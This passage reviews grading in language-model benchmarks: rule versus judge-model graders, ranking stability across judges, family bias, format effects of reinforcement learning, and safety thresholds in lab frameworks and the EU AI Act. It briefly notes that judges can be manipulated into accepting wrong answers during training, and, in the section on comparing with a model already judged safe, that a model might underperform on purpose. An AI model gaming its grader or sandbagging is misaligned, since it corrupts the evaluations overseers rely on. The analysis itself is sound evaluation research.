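Many judge models lean the other way. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment on MATH-500 in which a rule rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A judge model rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. The formula from the first section gives the scores that models would get with these error rates:

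| True share correct | Score from the rule | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71.7% | 73.8% |
| 60% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| 40% | 35.8% | 53.7% |

The two graders give the strongest model nearly the same score, but the judge scores the weakest almost 14 points too high. The judge also halves the gaps between models, while the rule preserves about 90% of each gap. *SLMJury* (2026) found a milder bias in the same direction. Its three best small judges made 60% to 65% of their errors by accepting wrong solutions.

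Other judges reject too many right answers. Huang and colleagues gave several small judges only the responses that a rule had failed to mark correct, as an evaluator might do to recover right answers the rule had missed. Qwen2.5-7B accepted just 51% of the right answers in this set, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for the task accepted 86%. The study's precision figures imply that both accepted only about 2% of the wrong answers. With a judge as a second check after the rule, the share of right answers accepted rose by about 3 percentage points, and over 98% of all accepted answers were still right.

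In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a harder test called VerifierBench. They began with more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models on 15 datasets and discarded those on which three Qwen2.5 judges agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the rest under several prompts. Human annotators labelled the responses that were still in dispute, and most of the test set comes from these. Judges therefore make many more errors on VerifierBench than they would on an ordinary benchmark. The table shows each judge's accuracy when it had to answer without reasoning first.

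| Judge | Mathematics | General reasoning | Knowledge | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66.6% | 85.4% | 84.0% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4% | 81.5% | 80.6% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.7% | 63.4% | 61.5% | 59.5% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 84.1% | 92.1% | 95.1% | 91.8% |

Mathematics was the hardest subject for most judges, including CompassVerifier-32B, which the team had trained for this task. The study reports accuracy, which doesn't show which way a judge errs, and F1 scores, which ignore correctly rejected answers. Together they put limits on how often a judge rejected right answers and how often it accepted wrong ones. In mathematics, GPT-4.1 must have rejected at least 64% of the right answers, and Qwen3-30B-A3B must have accepted at least 48% of the wrong ones.

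A judge's model family poorly predicts whether it will be strict or lenient. *U-MATH* (2024), a university mathematics benchmark that also tests judges, found that proprietary models tended to be strict and Qwen models lenient. On VerifierBench, however, the same calculation shows that Qwen2.5-7B rejected at least 70% of correct mathematics answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites AceMath-7B-RM, which accepts 2.0% of wrong responses but rejects 39.2% of correct ones. The review concludes that the direction of a grader's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, not on whether it is a rule or a language model.

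A strong judge model with an answer key can be more accurate than a good rule-based grader. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* collected 168 cases in which Math-Verify and the judge o3 disagreed, and human labels matched o3's verdict in 158 of them. In the large study of extraction and matching losses, people agreed with 97.5% of the judge's verdicts. Neither study used responses written to deceive the judge. Huang and colleagues found that some judges can be made to accept wrong answers, which is a particular danger when a model is trained to produce answers that a judge accepts.

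### Prompt, reasoning effort and version

A judge's accuracy can change considerably with its prompt. Liu and colleagues tested this on the hard part of VerifyBench, a similar collection by another team. Qwen2.5-72B gave the right verdict in 78.5% of cases with the prompt from the CompassVerifier project, but in fewer than 64% with the prompt supplied with VerifyBench. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by only about 3 points with the same change, so an evaluator can't assume that a prompt tested on one judge will suit another.

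Reasoning before the verdict helps most when the judge has to work out the answer itself. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, used JudgeBench, where the judge must pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 chose correctly in 84.4% of cases without reasoning and 93.1% with it. Subramanian also tested 14 fast models that return probabilities without writing any text. They scored between 66.6% and 84.6% without a reference answer. When given one, 11 of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, about the same as GPT-5.6 with reasoning. GPT-5.6 wrote the reference answers, so they were not a verified key.

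A detailed rubric may make scores depend less on which model does the grading. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) used several judge models to mark exam answers against rubrics, at three levels of reasoning effort. Changing the effort moved the scores by at most 0.006, and the choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variance in scores.

Newer or larger judges are not always better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and successive releases of MiniMax models. Of the steps to the next larger or newer judge, only the one from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters reliably improved grading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that a new version can change the overall level of scores without changing how well they separate good answers from bad, or change that separation without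 changing the overall level. It also found that newer versions were not consistently stricter or more lenient than older ones. If the new judge ranks the responses differently, the paper recommends regrading everything, because no single adjustment of the old scores can reproduce the new ranking.

### Changing the judge when there is one right answer

Most studies of judge changes report Spearman's rho, a rank correlation that takes into account how far each model moves. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

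rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Rho and Kendall's tau are both 1 when two rankings are identical, but small reorderings usually lower rho less than tau. If two adjacent models in a ranking of nine swap places, rho is 0.98 and tau is 0.94.

The cybersecurity audit compared two language models as graders. GPT-5.4 had graded the original responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded those of nine models on 22 tasks, a total of 437,508 verdicts. The two graders agreed on 99.6% of them. The rank correlation (rho) between the resulting model rankings was 0.98, so apparently only one pair of adjacent models swapped places. Much of the agreement is probably because the tasks included true-or-false questions, which leave little room for interpretation.

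Direct tests in mathematics are smaller. *Omni-MATH* (2024) reports that GPT-4o and Omni-Judge, a model trained to grade the benchmark's olympiad problems, ranked the tested models identically. But the developers had chosen the version of Omni-Judge that agreed best with GPT-4o, so the two judges were not independent.

*Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) varied the judge on mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Models could take up to 20 turns and ask questions before answering. Gemini 3 Flash stayed ahead of two other models under every judge, but its accuracy ranged from 59.6% to 69.2%. The judge was part of the conversation, so this range probably overstates how much scores would vary if different judges graded the same finished answers. Scale AI gives no estimate of how much changing the judge would move scores on the ordinary exam.

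*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which studied research-level mathematics without giving the judge an answer key, found that changing the prompt had little effect on rankings (rho of about 0.95 to 0.96 between prompts). However, it ranked candidate solutions rather than models, and each score was the average of 64 separate judgements. Scores would vary more at random in a benchmark that asks the judge only once per response.

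Changing the judge should affect a benchmark's total score less when the judge grades only some of the answers. *JFinBench* (2026) uses questions from Japanese financial exams, and its original judge graded 128 of each model's answers. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded them, no model's overall score changed by more than 1.7 points and the ranking stayed the same.

*Omni-Persona* (2026), a test of personalised assistants, shows the same effect within one benchmark. A judge grades responses to questions that models can answer from the material provided, and a keyword rule grades responses to questions that they can't. A new judge agreed with the original on 81% to 92% of the answerable questions, depending on the model being tested. Changing the judge affected the ranking based only on answerable questions more than the ranking based on calibrated accuracy, which presumably also includes the keyword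 scores.

### Changing the judge when a rubric decides

When a task has no single right answer, the judge checks each response against a rubric, a list of criteria written in advance. For three rubric-based benchmarks, reported results show how other judges graded the same responses.

*TutorCaseBench* (2026) tests how models respond to students with behavioural difficulties and counts a response as successful if it meets at least one criterion. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) had models write military planning briefs, which judges checked against 1,257 requirements. *ARE-bench* (2026) uses checklists to grade research agents. The table also includes the cybersecurity audit for comparison. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

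| Study | Kappa between judges | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audit, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| *TutorCaseBench*, three judges | 0.75–0.77 | 0.96–0.97 |
| *MA-Bench*, three judges | 0.61–0.70 | 0.89–0.94 |
| *ARE-bench*, three judges | 0.72 for one pair | 0.95 and 0.90 for two measures |

Judges disagree much more often about rubrics than about the cybersecurity questions, but they still rank the models similarly. In *MA-Bench*, each pair of judges disagreed on 15% to 20% of the verdicts. The two alternative judges were more lenient than the original by a roughly constant amount, so most models kept the same order. The formula for measured scores shows how this can happen. If a new judge accepts an extra 5% of the right answers and an extra 5% of the wrong ones, f falls by 0.05 and g rises by 0.05. The factor 1 − f − g stays the same, and every model gains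 5 points.

Two of the judges in *ARE-bench*, from DeepSeek and Qwen, gave different verdicts on 715 of 9,874 checklist items. In 648 of these cases, Qwen passed the item and DeepSeek failed it, so the overall pass rate was 88% with Qwen and 82% with DeepSeek. The models that changed rank were mostly next to each other in the ranking.

Models with neighbouring ranks often score too close together for any judge to separate them. The sixteen models in the main *MA-Bench* comparison scored between 0.30 and 0.57, each with a margin of error of about 0.08. A rho of 0.89 may therefore partly reflect unreliable differences between models.

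Three judges can produce similar rankings even though they match human experts to quite different degrees, so agreement between judges also doesn't show that they are right. Four trained planners graded 190 *MA-Bench* verdicts. The original judge's kappa with the majority of the planners was 0.54, compared with 0.43 and 0.34 for the alternative judges. The planners' average pairwise kappa with each other was only 0.43.

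A judge that agrees well with people on individual responses may still be unable to rank models with similar scores. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 scored agents' reasoning against a list of known facts. Its scores on 100 responses had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores. On the study's shopping tasks, the eight models' average reasoning scores ranged from 24.4% to 39.0%, with two models at 34.8% and 35.2%. A slight difference in how the judge treated those two models could reverse their order.

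### Proofs

Proofs fall between these two kinds of task. A grader can have a verified solution and a marking scheme, but a correct proof may use a completely different method. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) compared human and model graders on solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which is scored out of 42 points. All the model graders received the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded answer.

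| Grader | Score for o4-mini | Score for o3-mini | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 8.0 | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| o4-mini | 15.9 | 11.1 | 4.8 |
| o3-mini | 21.3 | 19.5 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 | 23.3 | 17.1 | 6.2 |

Every grader put o4-mini ahead of o3-mini, but all three model graders gave far too many points. When o3-mini was the grader, the gap between the two shrank to a quarter of its size. That grader gave its highest score to a third model, QwQ. The study suggests that QwQ's simpler solutions were easier for an automated judge to follow.

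*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) also found that its three judges differed greatly in strictness but ranked the models in nearly the same order. Doubao 1.6 passed the most proofs and Gemini 2.5 Pro the fewest.

Evaluators can make grading stricter by combining judges, as in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), where a proof passed only if all three judges passed it. The results differed from a human grader's on 121 of 1,000 proofs, with 76 wrong rejections and 45 wrong acceptances. The human had given 32 of the wrongly accepted proofs a 4 or 5 out of 7, which was not enough to pass. The judges could return only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so a proof judged mostly right but incomplete had to receive either almost no credit or a passing grade. Giving the same judges a wider choice of grades might have prevented some of these errors.

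### Whether judges favour their own model family

A judge that is equally strict with every model preserves their ranking, but one that favours models from its own family can change it. A family may also score well because its models are good, so an evaluator has to compare at least two judges to detect favouritism.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues calculate how much higher one judge scores its own model family than a second judge does, then subtract the same difference for all other families. If a judge scores its own family 5 points higher than the second judge does, and other families 4 points higher, the excess is 1 point. In *MA-Bench*, the excess ranged from −0.029 to +0.005 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1. Most judges scored their own families slightly more harshly. An effect of 0.03 is small compared with the margin of error, but it could reverse the order of Claude Opus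 5 and GLM-5.3, which scored 0.514 and 0.505.

The cybersecurity audit found an even smaller effect. GPT-5.4 scored itself 0.22 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, and it ranked first under both judges.

In Cahyono's *Remembered as Brief* (2026), two judges checked whether assistants' answers contained critical information listed in a key, such as a safety warning. They agreed on 82% of the items. GPT-5.6 Luna was the stricter judge for all five models tested, and it was strictest on GPT-6 Luna, the only one from its own family.

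The largest bias appeared in the grading of olympiad proofs, where o4-mini gave OpenAI's models 41.3% more points, a statistically significant effect. Claude 3.7, which is from a different family, also favoured OpenAI's models, by 8.1%, while o3-mini gave them 3.7% fewer points. Favouring a family is different from grading generously overall, since Claude gave both OpenAI models in the table more points than o4-mini did. These few studies suggest that family bias is small when a judge has a short answer or a precise checklist to work from. But the judges of the proofs were also older models, so the task may not be the only reason for the difference.

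Artificial Analysis tries to reduce family bias with panels of three judges from different companies. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work, each rubric check goes to one judge, which grades that check for every model. Each company's judge therefore decides only about a third of the checks. This limits how much a judge can raise its own family's scores but doesn't protect against errors that all the judges share. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study of nine leading judges whose errors overlapped so much that the nine together counted as about two independent votes.

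## How much of a ranking survives a change of rule

Replacing one capable judge model with another usually reorders only models with similar scores, but changing the rule for extracting answers, or labelling the options with digits instead of letters, can put a different model first. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has argued that rankings are generally more trustworthy than scores. His evidence comes mostly from image recognition, where answer formats hardly matter.

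### Hardt's case for rankings

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay by Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, looks back at the 2010s, when researchers ranked image classifiers on ImageNet, a large public dataset. The ranking largely agreed with the one on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and it carried over to many other datasets. Researchers later used noisy web data to build ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. They trained the main models of the period on it from scratch and got the same ranking. Accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that benchmarks reliably rank models but do not reliably measure how good each one is.

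In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Hardt accepts the usual criticisms of benchmarks, such as that researchers overfit to popular test sets, and adds that language models have made rankings less stable. Nobody knows how much test-like material a model saw in training, so a worse model may win because it was better prepared. Hardt proposes training all models on the same task-specific data before testing them. On leaderboards that combine many tasks, adding weak models can also change the order of the strongest ones, a problem he compares to voting. Quanta Magazine's interview with Hardt, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), reports that he considers AI benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

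A comparison of two classifiers can tolerate some error in individual labels. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove that, with a fixed budget for unreliable human labels, the best way to find the better classifier is to collect one label each for more items, rather than take the majority of several labels on fewer items.

Suppose the task has yes-or-no answers, each label is wrong 10% of the time, and the budget covers 300 labels. With one label per item, the measured gap between the classifiers is 80% of the true gap. With three per item, the majority label is wrong only 2.8% of the time and the measured gap is 94% of the true one, but the budget covers only 100 items. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so the gap relative to random error is proportional to 0.80 × √300, or 13.9, with single labels and 0.94 × √100, or 9.4, with three labels per item. Single labels therefore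 identify the better classifier more reliably, although both measured accuracies are further from their true values.

This example assumes that label errors affect both classifiers equally. If a grader misreads one model's answers more often than the other's, adding questions will only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* distinguishes relative scores, which show a direction, from absolute scores, which show a level. Hardt's argument supports only relative scores.

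### Changes that preserve most of the order

Rewording a benchmark's questions affects scores more than rankings. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that most models lost accuracy on paraphrased questions but largely kept their order. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) compared model rankings before and after changing the sentence structure of questions. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.99 on MMLU and 0.87 on both SQuAD, a reading test, and AMEGA, a test of medical guidelines. A tau of 0.87 means that about 6.5% of model pairs changed order.

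Rankings were less stable in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector. It compared 15 models on summaries of legal texts under three prompts and found an average tau of 0.68, which means that about 17 of the 105 model pairs changed order. Most changes were in the middle of the ranking, where scores were close, while the top and bottom groups stayed separate. All these studies changed the input and not the grading, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a grading rule that parses one model's answers more reliably than another's.

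Errors in an answer key are closer to a change of grading rule. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems run by Epoch AI and funded by OpenAI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the corrected version of 12 June, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 of the original 350 and removing 12.

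If all these errors had caused right answers to fail, a model that solved every problem would have scored 58% on the old version. As long as the faulty problems were as hard as the rest, gaps between models would also have shrunk to 58% of their true size. Correcting the key would then raise scores sharply without changing the order much, because every model was graded against the same faulty key. The changelog gives no scores from before and after the correction, so we can't tell from it how much the ranking actually changed.

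FrontierMath also avoids most extraction errors because a model submits its answer as a Python function that must return a specified type of object, such as an integer. Grading errors are therefore more likely to come from the answer key, which is the same for every model, than from the way a model phrases its answer.

For GPQA-Diamond, Epoch AI found that the scores developers report match those from independent runs, even though evaluators use different prompts. It concludes that the prompt typically has little effect on modern reasoning models in simple benchmarks like this one. This agreement suggests that the reported scores don't contain large errors, but it doesn't establish the order of models with similar scores. With 198 questions, a single run at 77% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, so two scores can count as matching and still differ by enough to change that order.

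### Grading effects and chance

The margin of error for a score p on n questions is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose a model correctly answers 21 of the 30 questions on one year's AIME. Its score is 70%, with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/30), or 16.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 86%. This calculation treats the 30 questions as a random sample of all the questions that might have appeared on the exam.

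The table compares this margin with the gains in earlier sections from replacing an older grader with Math-Verify.

| Test | Questions | Margin at a score of 70% | Gain from Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | ±16.4 points | 2.5 and 3.3 points for two Qwen3 models |
| MATH-500 | 500 | ±4.0 points | 18.2 and 22.8 points for the same models |
| MATH-Hard | 1,324 | ±2.5 points | 4.7 points on average for 3,751 models |

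On AIME, where answers are whole numbers, chance matters much more than the grader. On MATH-500, the grading effect is about five times the margin. Adding more questions reduces chance error, but a grader that rejects correct fractions will keep rejecting them on a longer test. When an evaluator regrades stored responses, no new responses are sampled, so any difference in the score for those responses, even of one question, is due to the change of rule.

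Models also give different answers each time they take the same test. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and found that scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points between runs. In a separate comparison with ten runs per model, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% (standard deviation 4.8 points), and DeepScaleR, a version of it with further training, averaged 37.0% (standard deviation 6.6 points).

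With one run each, the margin for the difference between these two models would be 1.96 × √(4.8² + 6.6²), or 16 points, about twice the actual difference of 8.3. With ten runs each, the margin falls to 5.1 points, and the improvement is clearly larger than chance would explain.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran two models through two different harnesses. R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% in both, while s1.1-7B scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other. Each score is an average of only three runs, so the 4.5-point difference could be due to chance.

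### The most exposed comparisons

Two models are most likely to swap places when their scores are close and they format their answers differently. Models from one family often format answers in similar ways, so a new rule tends to move their scores together. In the 36-model study of extraction and matching, for example, two Qwen-3 models fell on multiple choice while Gemma-3 27B rose.

Small models are more likely to lose accuracy when a test requires a skill they haven't yet learned, such as answering with a letter. But in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones when the wording of MMLU changed, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. One likely reason is that weak models already score close to guessing, so their scores have less room to fall.

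### A base model and its trained version

Training can make a model's answers easier for a grader to score correctly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a model's answers to mathematics or coding problems and rewards the correct ones. If the program reads only boxed answers, the model learns to box them. A benchmark that also reads only boxed answers will miss many right answers from the base model but few from the trained one.

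Estimates of how much of the reported gain from training is due to format range from 2% to 82%. Both figures are from *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026). Lyu generated responses from base models and their trained versions, then graded each set with several extraction rules. On a question about average speed, both versions of Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly, but the base model finished with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained version put the letter B in a box. The table shows how much training appeared to help on 500 ARC-Challenge questions under each rule.

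| Where the rule looks | Apparent gain from training |
|---|---|
| The last box only | +30.6 points |
| A box or an answer clearly stated in the text (Lyu's rule) | +9.8 points |
| A box first, then letters anywhere in the text | +1.0 points |
| A line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 points |

Lyu's rule probably still overstates this gain, because it missed some of the base model's answers that the rule in the next row found.

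For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice tests, the average gain was 22.5 points under rules from public code and 4.0 points under Lyu's rule, which puts the format share of the gain at 82%. The share was 77% when language models read a sample of the responses instead, and 56% for the one public rule that reads letters in the text as well as in boxes.

The 2% comes from a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different method. Its base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked, so training could do little to improve its formatting. Lyu had said in advance that a share below 40% on this pair would limit the main finding to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. The 82% isn't an estimate for published results, because Lyu used new prompts and applied box-reading rules to tests whose developers don't use them.

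Longer training can add real ability after the early gains in formatting. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. After brief training, the share of responses in the required format had risen from 9.2% to 53.3%. Strict accuracy, which requires that format, rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while lenient accuracy, which ignores it, changed much less. When the team restarted training from this plateau for another 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Strict accuracy also reached 40.8%, so the model no longer lost points because of formatting.

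Other researchers have rewarded models for format alone, whether or not the answer was right. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), this worked for the first 15 training steps as well as rewarding correct answers did, but accuracy then stopped improving. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports a gain of about 29 points on MATH-500 from a format reward. Rewarding correct answers to a single training problem gave 7.4 points more, so the format reward produced about four fifths as large a gain.

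*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found that a format reward added only 0.3, 3.7 and 1.0 points on MATH-500 in three of its tests. The base models may have differed in how often they already used the expected format. A format reward may also teach a model to finish its solutions, so its gains may not come entirely from easier answer extraction.

In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers about reinforcement learning. They found that most of the papers reported lower scores for the model before this training than its developer or independent testers did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the correctly measured score of the original model. They wrote that the likely causes include answer formats, parsing, token limits and sampling settings. However, they compared figures from different evaluation harnesses, and a better harness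 might have raised the trained models' scores too.

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran base and trained models through the same harness, with a grader that recognises equivalent expressions. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3%, and two versions trained with reinforcement learning scored 76.9% and 79.4%. A harness that reads only one format can't explain these gains. The developer's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%.

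Most of the gains over R1-Distill-1.5B disappeared in the rerun. Open-RS1's developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but it scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for the original. DeepScaleR was the only trained version with robust gains across the benchmarks. The study varied random seeds, sampling settings and software as well as prompts, so it doesn't show how much of the loss was due to format.

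Training can also raise a score by making a model attempt more questions. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested this on factual questions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions without an extractable answer, while a reasoning model of the same family and size, trained with reinforcement learning, left only 63. A score over all questions would favour the reasoning model, although the two models' accuracy was almost the same on the questions both answered, at 17.4% and 17.1%. Tu and colleagues still consider this kind of training effective, but argue that many reported gains are overstated.

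### Today's leading models

Most of this evidence comes from open models released between 2023 and early 2026, many of them small. No published study appears to have graded the same responses from the leading commercial models of late 2026 under several extraction rules, matching rules and judges. Some experiments with recent models fill part of this gap, such as the engineering benchmark that regraded responses from eleven models and the judge comparisons on military planning briefs.

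Large format failures should be rarer in the models at the top of current leaderboards. The newer commercial models in *The Format Tax* did slightly better when a prompt requested a particular format, and Epoch AI's check of GPQA-Diamond found no sign of large discrepancies. The reversals among small open models, where a bad rule cuts a score from 90% to 20%, are therefore a poor guide to how the top models would rank under a different rule.

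Leading models now score so close together on many tests that small errors can decide their order. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes GPQA as clearly saturated, meaning the best models score near the maximum. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

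Suppose one model answers 97% of the questions correctly and another 96%, and the grader makes no errors on the second. The first falls behind once the grader rejects just over 1% of its correct answers. If the models instead answered 80% and 72% correctly, the grader would have to reject more than 10%. On a test of 198 questions, a lead of one percentage point is about two questions, so chance could also reverse it.

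Results from one generation of models may also not hold for the next. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, judge models compared correct solutions on easy questions to predict how well the models that wrote the solutions would do on harder ones. This cut the prediction error to about a fifth of the error from saturated scores alone. But with judges from late 2024, the method underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

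In newer tests where models work as agents, the answer format may matter less than the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Epoch AI reports that changing this software on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The company that hosts an open model can also affect its score. Some hosts cut responses short or returned errors, which Epoch AI counted as wrong answers in this experiment. These problems were worse for the newly released GLM-4.6 than for established models such as Qwen3.

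## How labs and regulators use benchmark scores as safety thresholds

Before releasing a model, an AI company may compare the model's score on a biology or hacking test with a fixed threshold, or with the score of an older model it already considers safe. Anthropic also combines many benchmarks into an index and checks whether the index is rising faster than before. A grading error that shifts every score equally can move a model's score across a fixed threshold, but it has less effect on the comparison with an older model or on the index's rate of increase, provided the grading stays the same.

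### Thresholds in words and cutoffs in numbers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a document that names dangerous capabilities in advance and sets out what the company will do if a model has one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry group's overview of how its members test models, gives a typical example, the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No benchmark measures this ability directly, so companies test for skills that such a project would require and decide what score on each test would worry them.

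Some of these cutoffs appear in system cards, the reports on testing that companies publish with new models. The ones below date from 2025.

| System card | Test | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Long virology tasks | Above 80% suggests important help to an attacker, below 50% suggests none |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | The hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified | 50%, averaged over ten runs |
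| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | TroubleshootingBench, questions about failed laboratory procedures | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 experts with PhDs |

Anthropic's virology test has two cutoffs, and a score between them is inconclusive. OpenAI took its cutoff from human experts' scores. The Forum describes expert performance as a natural level for ruling out risk: if a novice with a model's help does far worse than an expert on the key tasks, the model probably hasn't removed the obstacle that the test represents. This reasoning assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. It also requires the company to grade people and models the same way, because graders may give a person's slightly unusual answer the benefit of the doubt but not a model's.

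Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below the capability levels in its framework so that the company can use tests to spot when a model is approaching one of those levels. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but the company concluded that the model had not reached the capability level.

Companies have also applied safeguards without a clear test result. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had dangerous biological capabilities, although it had not established that the model had them. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as highly capable in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. According to the Forum, expert judgement with a safety margin can supplement limited direct evidence. It adds that companies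 may report confidence intervals, because small differences in performance could affect the judgement.

A cutoff can't help rule out a capability once every new model exceeds it. By early 2026, Anthropic was reporting that all its tests of AI research ability were nearly saturated. So in its February 2026 risk report, it used other evidence to argue that its models weren't about to speed up AI development dramatically: internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey about how much the models helped.

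METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, reviewed that part of the report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Its earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Using staff estimates instead of benchmarks avoids the problems of an answer key, but the estimates can also be wrong and cannot be regraded.

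### Comparison with a model already judged safe

Companies can avoid choosing a cutoff by comparing a new model with one they have already examined, which the Forum calls a relative capability assessment. For instance, if a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model safe enough to release without special safeguards, the company can conclude that the new one is safe enough too. If it scores about the same as a model that needed safeguards, the company can give it the same safeguards.

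The Forum lists MMLU, GPQA and SWE-bench for these comparisons, along with LAB-Bench, which tests practical biology research, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which covers knowledge that could help an attacker. The general tests can reveal a jump in ability that the specialised tests miss, though they can't show that a model is dangerous. A company may start with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the first results come close to an area of concern.

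Hardt argues that rankings are more trustworthy than scores, which supports this method as long as both models are run in the same harness. The Forum warns that different developers may implement and score the same benchmark inconsistently. It recommends using the same prompting techniques for every model, repeating runs with varied prompts, and checking whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a refusal to answer. A model might also underperform on purpose.

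The closer the models are to a level of concern, the more accurate the comparison needs to be. The Forum considers a modest gain over the reference model acceptable if both models are far below that level, since even a large measurement error wouldn't bring the new model near it. Closer to the level, a small gain in score could be meaningful progress toward it. Many developers therefore decide in advance to run a fuller assessment after a certain gain or a certain amount of time, however far away the level of concern appears to be.

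A model can also gain a new kind of ability, such as guiding laboratory work from images, without scoring higher on existing tests. The Forum recommends that experts then judge whether the ability changes the risk, even if the model's general scores are below those of the leading models.

When a comparison can't show that a model is safe, a company can move to more demanding tests. One is what the Forum calls a bottleneck assessment, which checks whether the model has a specific skill that attackers need and currently lack. Another is a threat simulation, in which novices might try to carry out a harmless version of a dangerous laboratory procedure, some with the model and some with only ordinary online resources. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures the model's help more directly than a question-and-answer benchmark does. Such trials are expensive, and a company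 may not be able to run one for every model.

### The comparison in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes a similar comparison but uses training compute as the first test. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

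Article 52 requires a provider whose model crosses the compute threshold to notify the European Commission within two weeks. The provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with the notification that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the arguments, it treats the model as one with systemic risk.

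The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on the basis of criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of compute used for training
- the types of input and output
- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
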